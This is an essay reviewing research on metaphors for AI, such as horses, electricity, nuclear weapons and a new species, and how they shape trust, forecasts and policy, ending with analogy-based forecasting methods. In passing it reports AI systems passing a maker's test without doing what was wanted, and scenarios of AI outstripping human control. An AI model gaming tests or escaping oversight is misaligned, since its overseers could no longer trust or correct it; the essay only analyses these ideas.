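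The experiment is limited as evidence about AI today, because participants in 2020 may have expected little of any chatbot and did only one short task with it. The researchers also looked back at real products, including two Microsoft chatbots built on the same technology. Microsoft marketed Xiaoice as an "empathetic ear," and it attracted millions of users. The company dropped Tay, an "AI that's got no chill," after internet trolls abused it. Khadpe and colleagues acknowledge that the metaphors can't fully explain the different outcomes. They also did not ask in any of their studies what people expected AI in general to do to jobs or society.

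### Twelve thousand metaphors

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) studied the comparisons that Americans choose for themselves. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people a month in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, matching the American population by gender, age, ethnicity and education. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___" and then answered questions about trusting and using AI. The researchers discarded 276 answers that looked as though ChatGPT had written them, and kept about 11,800.

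To sort the answers, the researchers used a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A second program grouped similar lists into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. For instance, they merged answers about a chef combining ingredients with answers about stringing ideas together, and named the result "synthesizer."

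They also scored how human each metaphor made AI sound, using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in a sentence such as "AI is a teacher." Over the period, the metaphors' human-likeness rose by 34 percent and their warmth by 41 percent.

The metaphors were correlated with people's attitudes toward AI. Together with the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness, they accounted for 21 percent of the variation in trust and 18 percent in willingness to adopt AI. Of the 20 groups of metaphors, "god," "brain" and "thief" were the most informative, and people who called AI a thief trusted it less.

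Respondents' attitudes toward AI may have come before their metaphors, as the illustrator's may have, so the survey doesn't show that companies could win trust by getting people to stop saying "thief." Something else could also produce both the attitude and the metaphor. A programmer who uses AI all day may trust it and call it a brain because of that use, and she would probably still trust it if someone persuaded her to call it a hammer.

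Part of the link between warm metaphors and trust may also come from how warmth is measured. Cheng and colleagues define it as seeming friendly, trustworthy, kind and caring, which already includes trust. Calling AI a thief, for example, comes close to saying that you don't trust it. We would therefore expect people who offer warmer metaphors to report more trust.

The change over time is hard to interpret for similar reasons. AI products improved a lot between the spring of 2023 and the summer of 2024, and many more people had tried one by the end. People may have described AI as warmer because chatbots had become more pleasant. The survey also recruited new participants each month, so it can't show whether individuals changed their metaphors before or after their attitudes. Following the same people for a year would provide better evidence of which changed first, though a third factor could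 still have caused both changes.

Cheng and colleagues cite the crime experiments as evidence that metaphors can change behavior without people noticing. Given how the replications turned out, those experiments are a weak basis for inferring causation from a correlation. Cheng and colleagues' own data are much better evidence of what Americans thought about AI, which they mainly set out to measure.

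### Does human-like language make AI sound like a replacement?

Many critics worry about a broader kind of comparison, the everyday habit of describing AI as if it were a person that thinks, decides and hallucinates. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of this debate, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that such descriptions influence how people understand AI systems and which roles society lets them take on. If so, people who read that AI "thinks" should be more likely to believe that it will replace workers.

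Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited published articles about AI into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do," while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them." Some participants read about language models like ChatGPT, and others read about the recommendation systems that pick videos and products. Each packet was seven or eight pages long. The researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, which left 815 people.

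Before and after reading, participants answered questions on five subjects, including replacement. For example, they said whether AI would manage treatment at least as well as human doctors in 10 to 20 years, and whether they would prefer an AI system to a human teacher.

Hou and colleagues found that the wording had little or no effect. They based this on Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and can therefore favor the hypothesis of no effect. A nonsignificant result in an ordinary significance test might just mean that the sample was too small. They also mention two earlier studies in which human-like or trust-related wording had no overall effect on judgments of AI products.

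This result is a problem for a common account of how replacement analogies arise, in which people first describe AI in human terms and then find it obvious that it will take over from humans. The experiment doesn't rule out that account. People have heard AI described as a thinking machine for decades, so one article more or less may not matter. Participants also answered the same replacement questions before and after, so some may have repeated their earlier answers. But anyone who claims that such wording has a large immediate effect has to explain why there was none in this experiment.

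A fifth group, of 97 people, read three unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues included this "Doomsday" packet to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind, and these readers' views did shift substantially. The packet doesn't test the nuclear comparison, because its readers also got different facts, arguments and warnings from everyone else. It might have worked just as well without the sentence about nuclear weapons.

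### The experiment that is missing

A search of research papers posted since 2025 found no experiment that gives people different historical comparisons for AI, such as electricity, nuclear weapons or the industrial revolution, and then measures their forecasts or policy preferences. It also found no direct test of a replacement analogy. The search may have missed relevant studies, but very little of the extensive writing about these comparisons measures how they affect an audience.

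*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes the comparison between AI and nuclear technology as especially common and influential in academic, policy and public debate. It also finds that scholars often use the comparison in ways that don't depend on the two technologies being alike. For example, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Ordinary readers may also respond to a comparison by listing the differences, which could push them away from the conclusion its author intended.

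An experiment on the horse comparison would not be hard to design. Everyone would read the same page about what AI can do in an office, followed by a paragraph chosen at random:

- Nothing further, as a baseline.
- The story of American farm horses and tractors.
- The same argument about cost and demand, with no mention of horses.
- The story of bank tellers and cash machines up to 2010, before teller jobs declined.
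- The same story up to 2023, with the decline included.

Participants would then estimate how many office jobs there will be in ten years for every 100 today, and divide a fixed sum of public money between retraining, payments to people who lose their jobs, and tax cuts. They would also say whether they expect AI to take over whole jobs or only some tasks, and whether cheaper office work would lead companies to want more of it. Those answers would show whether a comparison changes the assumptions behind a forecast or only how pessimistic it is. The researchers would repeat all the questions a month later.

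The most informative result would be the difference between the second and third groups. If both expect fewer jobs than the baseline group, and by the same amount, then the argument persuaded them and the horse comparison added nothing. If readers of the horse story expect even fewer jobs than the second group, the comparison had an effect of its own. The two teller groups read about the same machines and the same work, so a difference between their forecasts would mean that people are basing their forecasts on how the story ends.

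The texts would need testing beforehand. Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected that "problem" is not a neutral substitute for "beast," because the words also differ in how vivid and alarming they are. A paragraph about vanishing horses is likewise bound to be gloomier than one about bank tellers in 2010, so the version without horses would have to be equally gloomy for a fair comparison.

It would also need far more people than most of these studies had. Researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, or 7,800 across all five, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent in any yes-or-no answer at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a gap as large as the one in the first crime experiment would take about 106 people in each group. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky paid their online participants $1.60 for a survey of five or six minutes. At that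 rate, participant payments for the first round would total about $12,500.

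## Rival comparisons for AI and the policies that follow from them

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but people who make or influence policy have left essays, policy papers and court filings. These show which comparison each writer chose and what policy the writer wanted. They are weaker evidence of what effect the comparison had, since someone who already wants strict controls on AI has good reason to compare it to the atomic bomb.

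### Fifty-five descriptions of AI

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the researcher Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI from expert, political and public debate and sorted them into five groups:

- Essence, or what AI is: a brain, a black box, an alien.
- Operation, or how it works: an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids."
- Relation, or how people stand toward it: a tool, an animal, a slave, humanity's successor.
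- Function, or what people use it for: a companion, a weapon, the new electricity.
- Impact, or its side effects: a pollutant, a source of catastrophic risk.

The function group includes "labor substitute," the replacement analogy for workers, and "labor enhancer." Maas notes that "labor substitute" directs policymakers toward retraining, compensation and economic disruption. Someone who thinks of AI as a "black box" will ask for explanations of how a system reached its decision, and may never consider retraining.

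Maas thinks a metaphor can affect policy at five stages. During invention, it can attract engineers or put them off. In the early 2000s, after General Motors canceled its EV1 electric car, the phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers interested in electric vehicles. Later, a metaphor can affect which scholars study a technology's effects, as when the likeness between software code and legal text drew in lawyers. It can also help put an issue on the regulatory agenda or keep it off. Once policymakers take up the issue, the metaphor can steer them toward some solutions, so that people who call AI a "product" turn to product safety law. Finally, it can influence how legislators and judges treat the technology.

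For over a decade, the US military described the internet and related systems as "cyberspace," a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. Maas says this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. It may have, but the armed forces had networks to defend whatever they were called, and we can't test what would have happened under a different term. Maas also cites the first beast-and-virus experiment, which has not held up well. The survey is more useful as a catalog of comparisons than as evidence of their influence.

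Maas writes that an analogy can't really be "wrong," only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable for the comparison of AI to a "mirror to humanity," but some analogies imply factual claims that people can check.

### The collage tool and the art inspector

In class actions over the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, plaintiffs accusing the companies of copyright infringement called the generators "essentially sophisticated collage tools." They claim that the model stores compressed copies of the pictures used in training and that each new image is a mash-up of them.

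Critics replied that current models do not store compressed copies. According to Maas's survey, they suggested comparing the model to an "art inspector" who takes every possible measurement of a picture. If that comparison is right, copyright law either doesn't govern training or allows it as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

In both comparisons, whether the model infringes depends largely on what it contains. A collage may infringe because it contains pieces of somebody else's picture, while an inspector's notebook doesn't because it contains only measurements. Researchers can investigate what a model contains by trying to make it reproduce pictures from its training data. It might reproduce a few pictures that appeared in the data many times and nothing recognizable from the rest, in which case each comparison would be right about some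 of the pictures.

The inspector comparison has weaknesses too. An inspector can measure a painting without copying it, but a company has to copy pictures onto its computers to train a model on them. The trained model can then produce many pictures in the style of the originals, which inspectors don't usually do. Whether either difference matters is a legal question that the comparison can't settle.

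The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* describes a similar dispute about chatbots. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for illegal content that other people create. If courts treat a chatbot like a search engine, its maker will probably get this protection. If they decide that the chatbot creates content, the maker could be liable for what it writes. A chatbot that finds a web page and summarizes it wrongly has acted partly as a search engine and partly as a creator of content.

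### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology," Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for treating AI like earlier inventions. By "normal" they mean that people can keep AI under control as a tool and that its largest effects will take decades. They don't mean that AI is minor, since their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet.

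*AI as Normal Technology* borrows the idea of diffusion, the gradual process by which people and organizations learn to use something new. In slides from a talk on the paper, Narayanan divides this process into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is a product. Individuals may soon use the editor to make simple apps, but a company that wants to reorganize around it has to change its workflows, contracts and job descriptions. Factories took decades to get from the first electric motors to a motor on every machine.

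In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that AI's harms, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene after a company develops it. They want governments to be wary of restricting development and to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example of a slow institution is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

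The main critic is the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself to far beyond human ability within a few years. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users. Their essay had argued that institutions such as hospitals adopt AI slowly, partly because of failures like a sepsis-prediction tool that missed two-thirds of cases. The reply argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to buy anything.

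Narayanan and Kapoor give a very different figure. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The two surveys can't have measured the same thing. "Clinical decisions" might include looking up a drug interaction, and a doctor who did that once would count as a user. Each side can cite a figure that supports its view until somebody measures how often doctors use AI, for what, and whether it changes the treatment.

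The choice of precedent has the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed a comparison with the personal computer, which 20 percent of Americans adopted within three years, while 40 percent adopted generative AI within two. They warned that comparing these rates ignores the high price of a PC and how little most people used AI, which accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours in August 2024. Another critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, instead compares AI with smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off in years rather than decades. These are all fairly normal technologies, so a person can accept the comparison with earlier inventions and still expect fast change.

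The critics' best argument is that AI companies can use their newest models for AI research without a regulator's approval, and their staff already know how to use them. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself in this way within 2 to 10 years, and then to help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't overcome bottlenecks outside the system. Even if AI were brilliant at chemistry, testing a drug on patients would still take time. That is a good answer about hospitals, but a weaker one about AI laboratories, where many experiments need only computers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

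They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument, because it is about how fast society changes. On that view, the AI proof about fluid flow in September 2026 is not evidence against them. Their argument would be weaker if hospitals, courts and insurers reorganized their work around AI in two or three years.

### Markets, libraries and bureaucracies

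In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large AI models with print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. They think electricity is the wrong kind of precedent because, although it changed society, it wasn't itself a way of organizing people or passing on what they know.

One comparison likens language models to markets and government statistics because all three summarize information. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can buy less of it without knowing that a harvest failed on another continent. The price compresses a great deal of information into one number and discards the rest. A language model compresses a huge body of human writing and can also rearrange it on request. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants.

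Farrell and colleagues compare AI with earlier social technologies such as print and markets. They expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare ones, which could make culture more uniform. They also expect a conflict between people who produce information and companies that distribute it, as happened with newspapers and the internet. The comparison gives no timetable. Their remedies resemble those for the earlier technologies. People had to fight for editors, peer review and libel law in print, and for deposit insurance and securities regulators in markets.

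Farrell and Cosma Shalizi develop the political side in the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). Their best example is the 19th-century grain market in Chicago, where buyers needed a few standard grades to trade wheat without inspecting it. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good wheat into poor wheat to reach a higher grade, and farmers felt robbed by a system that looked purely technical. A grade, like any summary, leaves something out, and people who know what it leaves out can profit. A job applicant who learns what an AI screening program looks for can exploit it in a similar way.

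Farrell and Shalizi also describe a replacement analogy being used in government. Shortly after Donald Trump's election to a second term, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to shrink the federal administration, whether firing many expert employees would endanger national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those positions anyway. This is one remembered conversation, and Farrell and Shalizi accept that the cuts had many causes. By December 2026, AI could do many office tasks but not everything those employees had done.

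The forecast also assumed that officials only carry out orders. During the Depression, the officials who ran the Work Projects Administration had to choose between helping unemployed people at once and spending the money where it would most help the economy. An AI system can suggest a balance between the two, but there is no agreed way to score its answer, so there is no clear way to train it to do better.

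Events since 2025 have made the social-technology view harder to defend in its original form. Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents" and that scaling them up wouldn't change this. Companies have since built language models into agents that operate other software and work in teams of thousands, which no library catalog does. The 2026 paper still calls it a category error to think of these models as self-motivated agents in the making, and points out that people have long talked about markets and bureaucracies as if they had minds.

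That reply addresses motives better than abilities, since a market has no motives and can still put a whole town out of work. So the comparison may be defensible if its supporters drop the suggestion that a social technology can't act, and keep the questions about who owns it and whose knowledge it uses. The 2025 article also allows that some future AI might be an intelligent agent, in which case the comparison would no longer fit.

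### Wheat, horses and new species

*AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on December 1, compares AI to much older technologies. Ruby defines a technology as anything people have designed or shaped to suit their needs, which includes dogs but not wolves. People built the car from parts, and its engineers can explain why each part is there. Ruby thinks AI is more like wheat and horses, which nobody assembled.

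Leontief compared human workers to horses, but Ruby compares the technology to horses and people to their breeders.

The comparison is right about an important part of how companies make AI. Engineers write the training program, but the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, and nobody chooses them one by one. The Knight Institute paper argues for a different comparison, but it also says that much of what happens inside a language model remains obscure, and it likens getting one to work well to "alchemy."

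If AI resembles a bred animal in this respect, its makers can't predict its behavior from a blueprint and will have to control it much as breeders and riders control horses, by selecting, testing, training and fencing. They should also expect traits they didn't intend. In Maas's survey, the related image of AI as an evolutionary process draws attention to "perverse" solutions, in which a system passes its maker's test without doing what the maker wanted. Comparing AI to an animal also raises the questions of who is liable when it hurts someone and whether it deserves protection from cruelty.

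Horse breeding is a poor guide to how fast AI will develop, because a breeder has to wait years for each generation and an AI company doesn't. More fundamentally, wild horses ate, fled and reproduced long before anyone rode them, and breeding only modified those drives. An AI model has no such past, and its owner can copy it exactly or go back to an earlier version. Ruby's comparison still holds if the point is only that people can shape and use something they don't fully understand. It would need further evidence to support the idea that AI will have drives of its own.

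People who call AI a new species think it could stop being a human tool. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993, in a passage Farrell quotes in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, that a machine more intelligent than humans would no more be their tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins. Vinge thought the change might take hours. In *AI 2027* it takes a few years, and one ending includes human-like creatures, bred by AI, that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves." Anyone who expects this will want governments to act before such a system exists, because governments may be unable to act afterward.

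Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence can't be measured on one scale across species, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people get most of their power from tools, and that AI could be another tool. The AI Futures Project parodies the objection by arguing that no machine can be larger than a human, because "size" might mean length, weight or volume. Its point is that a jumbo jet is still larger than a human, whichever measure is used. In the same way, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

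This reply is fair about measurement, but it doesn't address the point about power. Mozart was probably cleverer than many of the aristocrats who paid him, and they stayed in charge. Whether people would keep control of AI, as those patrons did of Mozart, or have no more power over it than a tree shrew had over him depends on how wide the gap in intelligence becomes and on what AI controls. We can't determine either from the comparison with species.

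### Nuclear weapons

People draw two different lessons from comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Some want to develop AI faster because they think the first country to succeed will gain a lasting advantage. Others want to limit who has it because they think the danger grows as more countries and groups acquire it. Maas groups both concerns under the idea of AI as a "critical strategic asset."

President Trump described AI as a race at the United Nations in September 2026, when he proposed renaming it "super intelligence" and said that whoever won it "wins." *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes the speech as an example of metaphors that misdirect policy. Although Trump didn't mention the atomic bomb, his speech follows the same logic as the race to build it. The first American atomic test gave that race a clear date of victory, but nobody has said what a country would have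 to build to win the AI race.

People who want to limit the spread of AI sometimes propose a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan doubt this would work. Nuclear controls took treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. To stop the spread, a government would have to license new models and restrict those that anyone can download, then do the same for the next powerful digital technology.

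Supporters of controls could answer that advanced chips are a physical bottleneck whose export a government can restrict. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls as a modest and legitimate measure, but think the controls can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. Even that delay may be useful. If a new model can find security flaws in hospital software, its maker could give hospitals access first, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that such a head start can help defenders. The nuclear comparison may therefore support a short delay, but not a lasting monopoly.

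Kapoor and Narayanan prefer precedents from computer security. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that in its first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions on the internet. The government also tried to restrict encryption software but later gave up most of those restrictions. Encryption made online banking possible. For years, programmers have had free tools that find software flaws far faster than any unaided person, and those tools are now a standard part of defense.

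Maas's survey identifies a gap in this analogy too. Publishing a software flaw has usually helped defenders because they can fix the program, but society can't install a patch against a new kind of fraud or propaganda. Biological attacks are also a hard case for the software comparison, and here the nuclear example may be more useful than Kapoor and Narayanan allow. They point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA. That is a physical bottleneck too, though in the laboratory supply chain rather than the AI model.

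### What each comparison takes for granted

None of these comparisons requires all five assumptions of a full replacement analogy, but each requires an assumption that a simple comparison between AI and a human worker doesn't.

| Comparison | Replacement assumptions | What it assumes instead or as well |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Drops same surroundings and replacement as a whole unit | Organizations will change about as slowly as they did before |
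| Markets and libraries | Drops the human yardstick | Models will go on depending on human knowledge and won't pursue aims of their own |
| Wheat and horses | Makes no claim about replacement | People will remain able to select and restrain what they have bred |
| A new species | Keeps the human yardstick and replacement as a whole unit | Greater intelligence brings greater power |
| Nuclear weapons | Drops the human yardstick but treats one use as the only one that matters | Governments can control a scarce ingredient, or one country can win |

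A writer can hold one of these views in general and still use a replacement analogy for a particular point. The AI Futures Project, for instance, attributes the quick uptake of AI to its similarity to a person, because a lawyer can consult it as they would a paralegal. This assumes that AI fills an existing role while the rest of the office stays the same. It's a plausible account of why people start using AI quickly, but it doesn't help much in predicting how an office will work once nobody needs that role.

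All five rows treat AI as one thing. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend films and match photographs of faces. If Bender is right, policymakers could reasonably compare a model that helps design viruses with enriched uranium, and transcription software with the electric typewriter. The argument is less persuasive about the largest language models, because the same system can write code, draft letters and prove theorems. A government regulating such a model by its use would have to apply several comparisons at once.

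### The claim that nothing like AI has happened before

Some people reject every comparison in the table because they think AI is moving too fast, or affects too much, for history to be a useful guide. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a precedent because machines may now replace mental as well as physical labor, an argument Leontief made in 1983.

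This claim depends on a forecast about what AI will become. Theahura (2026) says so openly in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that the whole debate depends on whether AI will keep acquiring abilities until it covers "the full range of human capacity." Theahura thinks it is almost a tautology that no jobs will remain if it does, and that some will remain if it doesn't. Theahura sees no reason why AI would stop before that point, since companies can pay people to record how they do any task and train the next model on the recordings.

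That argument is serious, but its conclusion isn't true by definition, since it also depends on what AI costs and whether customers want a human. The argument also shares the two strongest assumptions of a replacement analogy, that AI should be measured by human abilities and that it will take over all of them. A person who says that AI has no precedent may therefore be relying on the horse comparison without mentioning horses.

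The claim about speed depends even more on history, because calling AI the fastest-spreading technology ever, as the AI Futures Project tentatively does, means comparing it with earlier ones. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Netflix started with a small catalog and charged a subscription, and that the social network Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT at first and then became "something of a dud." Sign-up counts show how quickly people can try a free product that needs no new equipment. The claim that AI is too fast for any comparison requires evidence that the slower stages of a technology's spread have sped up too.

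In a 2010 essay that Farrell quotes at length, Shalizi wrote that the Singularity, the moment when technology makes the future impossible to predict, "has happened," and that people call it the Industrial Revolution. It brought exponential and unpredictable technological growth, disoriented whole societies, and created vast impersonal systems that nobody controlled. On this view, people have also felt before that they were living through something unprecedented. People in the 19th century did face changes without a precedent, but many of them coped badly, and the fact that they coped doesn't guarantee that people will cope with the next change.

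Narayanan and Kapoor concede to their critics that prediction has limits. They say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They accept a similar limit on predicting AI and don't try to look beyond the next few decades. Their critics think the limit could be only a few years away.

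People who reject every historical comparison still need a basis for their forecasts, and they usually extend the recent trend in AI's abilities into the future. This is also an argument from past cases. It assumes that the next five years of AI will resemble the last five, and all of its cases come from one short period of one technology.

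## Methods for forecasting from analogies and how well they score

Extrapolating from AI's recent progress and citing what happened to farm horses are both ways of reasoning from past cases. Researchers can score both kinds of forecast once the outcome is known. Hardly anyone has done this for forecasts about AI and jobs, but researchers have scored forecasts about strikes, films, government programs and the cost of roads. In most of these tests, people who compared several cases by a fixed procedure did better than people who relied on their judgment or a single favorite comparison. But the gains were often modest, and some of the tests were very small.

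### Structured analogies

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong began by measuring how well people predict without any method. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), they gave experts and university students descriptions of eight real conflicts, all obscure or disguised. For each conflict, participants picked which of three to six possible decisions they thought the parties had made.

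| Conflict | Random guessing | Students correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand public money | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| A manufacturer proposes a new arrangement with retailers | 33% | 5% | 38% |
| A phone company attempts a hostile takeover | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Football players want a bigger share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 18% |
| A company considers a controversial investment | 33% | 29% | 36% |
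| An employee resists the downgrading of her job | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Countries prepare for war over water | 33% | 45% | 50% |
| Nurses strike for equal pay | 33% | 68% | 73% |
| Average | 28% | 29% | 32% |

The experts barely beat the students, and neither group did much better than guessing. Long experience didn't help either, since experts with less than five years in conflict management were right 36 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those with more.

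Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, then tested a procedure on eight such conflicts:

1. An administrator describes the situation and its possible outcomes to a panel of experts.
2. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible.
3. The expert notes how each case resembles the present one and how it differs, and rates the similarity.
4. The expert matches the outcome of each case to one of the possible outcomes.
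5. The administrator takes the outcome of each expert's most similar case, and the most common one becomes the forecast.

For the nurses, a mediator might list a teachers' strike that ended in a compromise and rate it 8 out of 10, then a dock strike that the employers won and rate it 4. The administrator would record "compromise", the outcome of the higher-rated strike, for that mediator. The textbook section *Forecasting by analogy* also has the administrator derive the forecast by a set rule. This makes it harder for experts to adjust the forecast after seeing what outcome their cases suggest, although they can still list cases selectively.

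Experts who used the procedure were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those who didn't. Experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time. But experts were not randomly assigned to that group, and conflicts that bring several cases to mind may simply be easier to predict.

The samples were also small. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003), an earlier account of the experiments, reported 60 individual forecasts made with structured analogies, of which 45 percent were correct, and 96 made without a method, of which about a third were correct. If we treat every forecast as independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

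Role-playing was more accurate than analogies in those tests. When students each played one of the parties in a conflict, their decision matched the real one 62 percent of the time. Role-playing suits a strike, which a few people can settle in a room, but it would be hard to act out ten years of a labor market.

A later test came closer to forecasting technology. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government programs in a European Union country. One program paid students up to €400 toward a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgment. Another twenty first listed and rated similar cases, then made the final forecast themselves instead of leaving it to an administrator.

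The analogies reduced the average error from 95 percent of the true figure to 87 percent. They improved the forecasts on three of the five questions and worsened them on the other two. One likely reason for these mixed results is that the experts each thought of only about one similar case.

Two other groups did better. Ten experts used the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their average error was 69 percent. Five experts met for dinner, pooled their analogies and agreed on a forecast, with an average error of 43 percent. But the Delphi group's initial forecasts, made with unaided judgment, were already better than the first group's on four of the five questions, so part of the improvement probably came from who was in the group. The five experts at the dinner were also among the more expert participants. The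 results for pooling analogies are encouraging, but they come from a single meeting.

### One comparison or many

Executives often rely on very few cases. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the head of a major film studio says he typically used one earlier film to forecast a new film's revenue, and never more than two.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested whether using more cases improves forecasts. In their film study, people rated how similar an unreleased film was to earlier ones, and the researchers combined the earlier films' revenues into a forecast, adjusting for advertising and for whether the film was a sequel. Across 19 films, the forecasts' errors were less than half as large as those of regression models, which estimate revenue statistically from a film's characteristics.

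A simple way to combine such cases is a weighted average. If *s* is a case's similarity rating and *y* is its outcome, then for three cases:

forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + s₃y₃) / (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)

Suppose three earlier films earned $40 million, $100 million and $160 million, and raters scored their similarity to the new film at 8, 5 and 2. The forecast is the average of their earnings weighted by similarity, (320 + 500 + 320)/15, or $76 million. A studio head who used only the most similar film would forecast $40 million. Averaging prevents a single unusual film from determining the forecast, though it isn't necessarily more accurate in any one case.

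The other study by Lovallo and colleagues found that private-equity investors, who buy companies to sell them at a profit, made better forecasts from a broad class of past deals than from a few familiar ones. McKinsey Quarterly describes what appears to be the same experiment. A team first planned one investment step by step and expected a return of about 50 percent. The team then compared that investment with categories of similar investments and found that its forecast was more than double the average return on the closest ones.

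Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* reports that Lovallo had expected the opposite, that investors would be better at judging deals they had researched exhaustively. This team's investment may have been unusually good, but most investors can't be right that their deal will earn twice what similar deals earn.

To decide whether a forecast needs analogies, Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, suggest checking whether you can write confident "if–then" statements about what leads to success. When McDonald's chooses a US restaurant site, it can predict sales from traffic, population and nearby competitors, so it has little need for analogies. It has no such model for the public backlash over obesity. They suggest it look at how companies in tobacco, gambling, firearms and soft drinks handled similar backlashes. Forecasts about AI and employment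 are much more like the obesity problem.

Collecting cases can be quick. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, took a little over 36 hours to compile a list of 53 past counterinsurgency conflicts, with their strategies and outcomes, to compare with the war in Iraq.

### Reference class forecasting

In the late 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that forecasters correct their estimates using the record of a set of similar cases, called a reference class. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) explain that people need this correction because decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and forecast from their own plans. They call this the inside view. The outside view is a forecast from the reference class.

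Kahneman had learned this from experience. In the 1970s he was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and everyone on it expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. The team's expert on curricula, who had also given an optimistic estimate, then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. The team finished eight years later.

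The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a standard method for construction projects. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first use, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Flyvbjerg blames bad estimates on optimism and on what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which planners understate costs to get a project approved.

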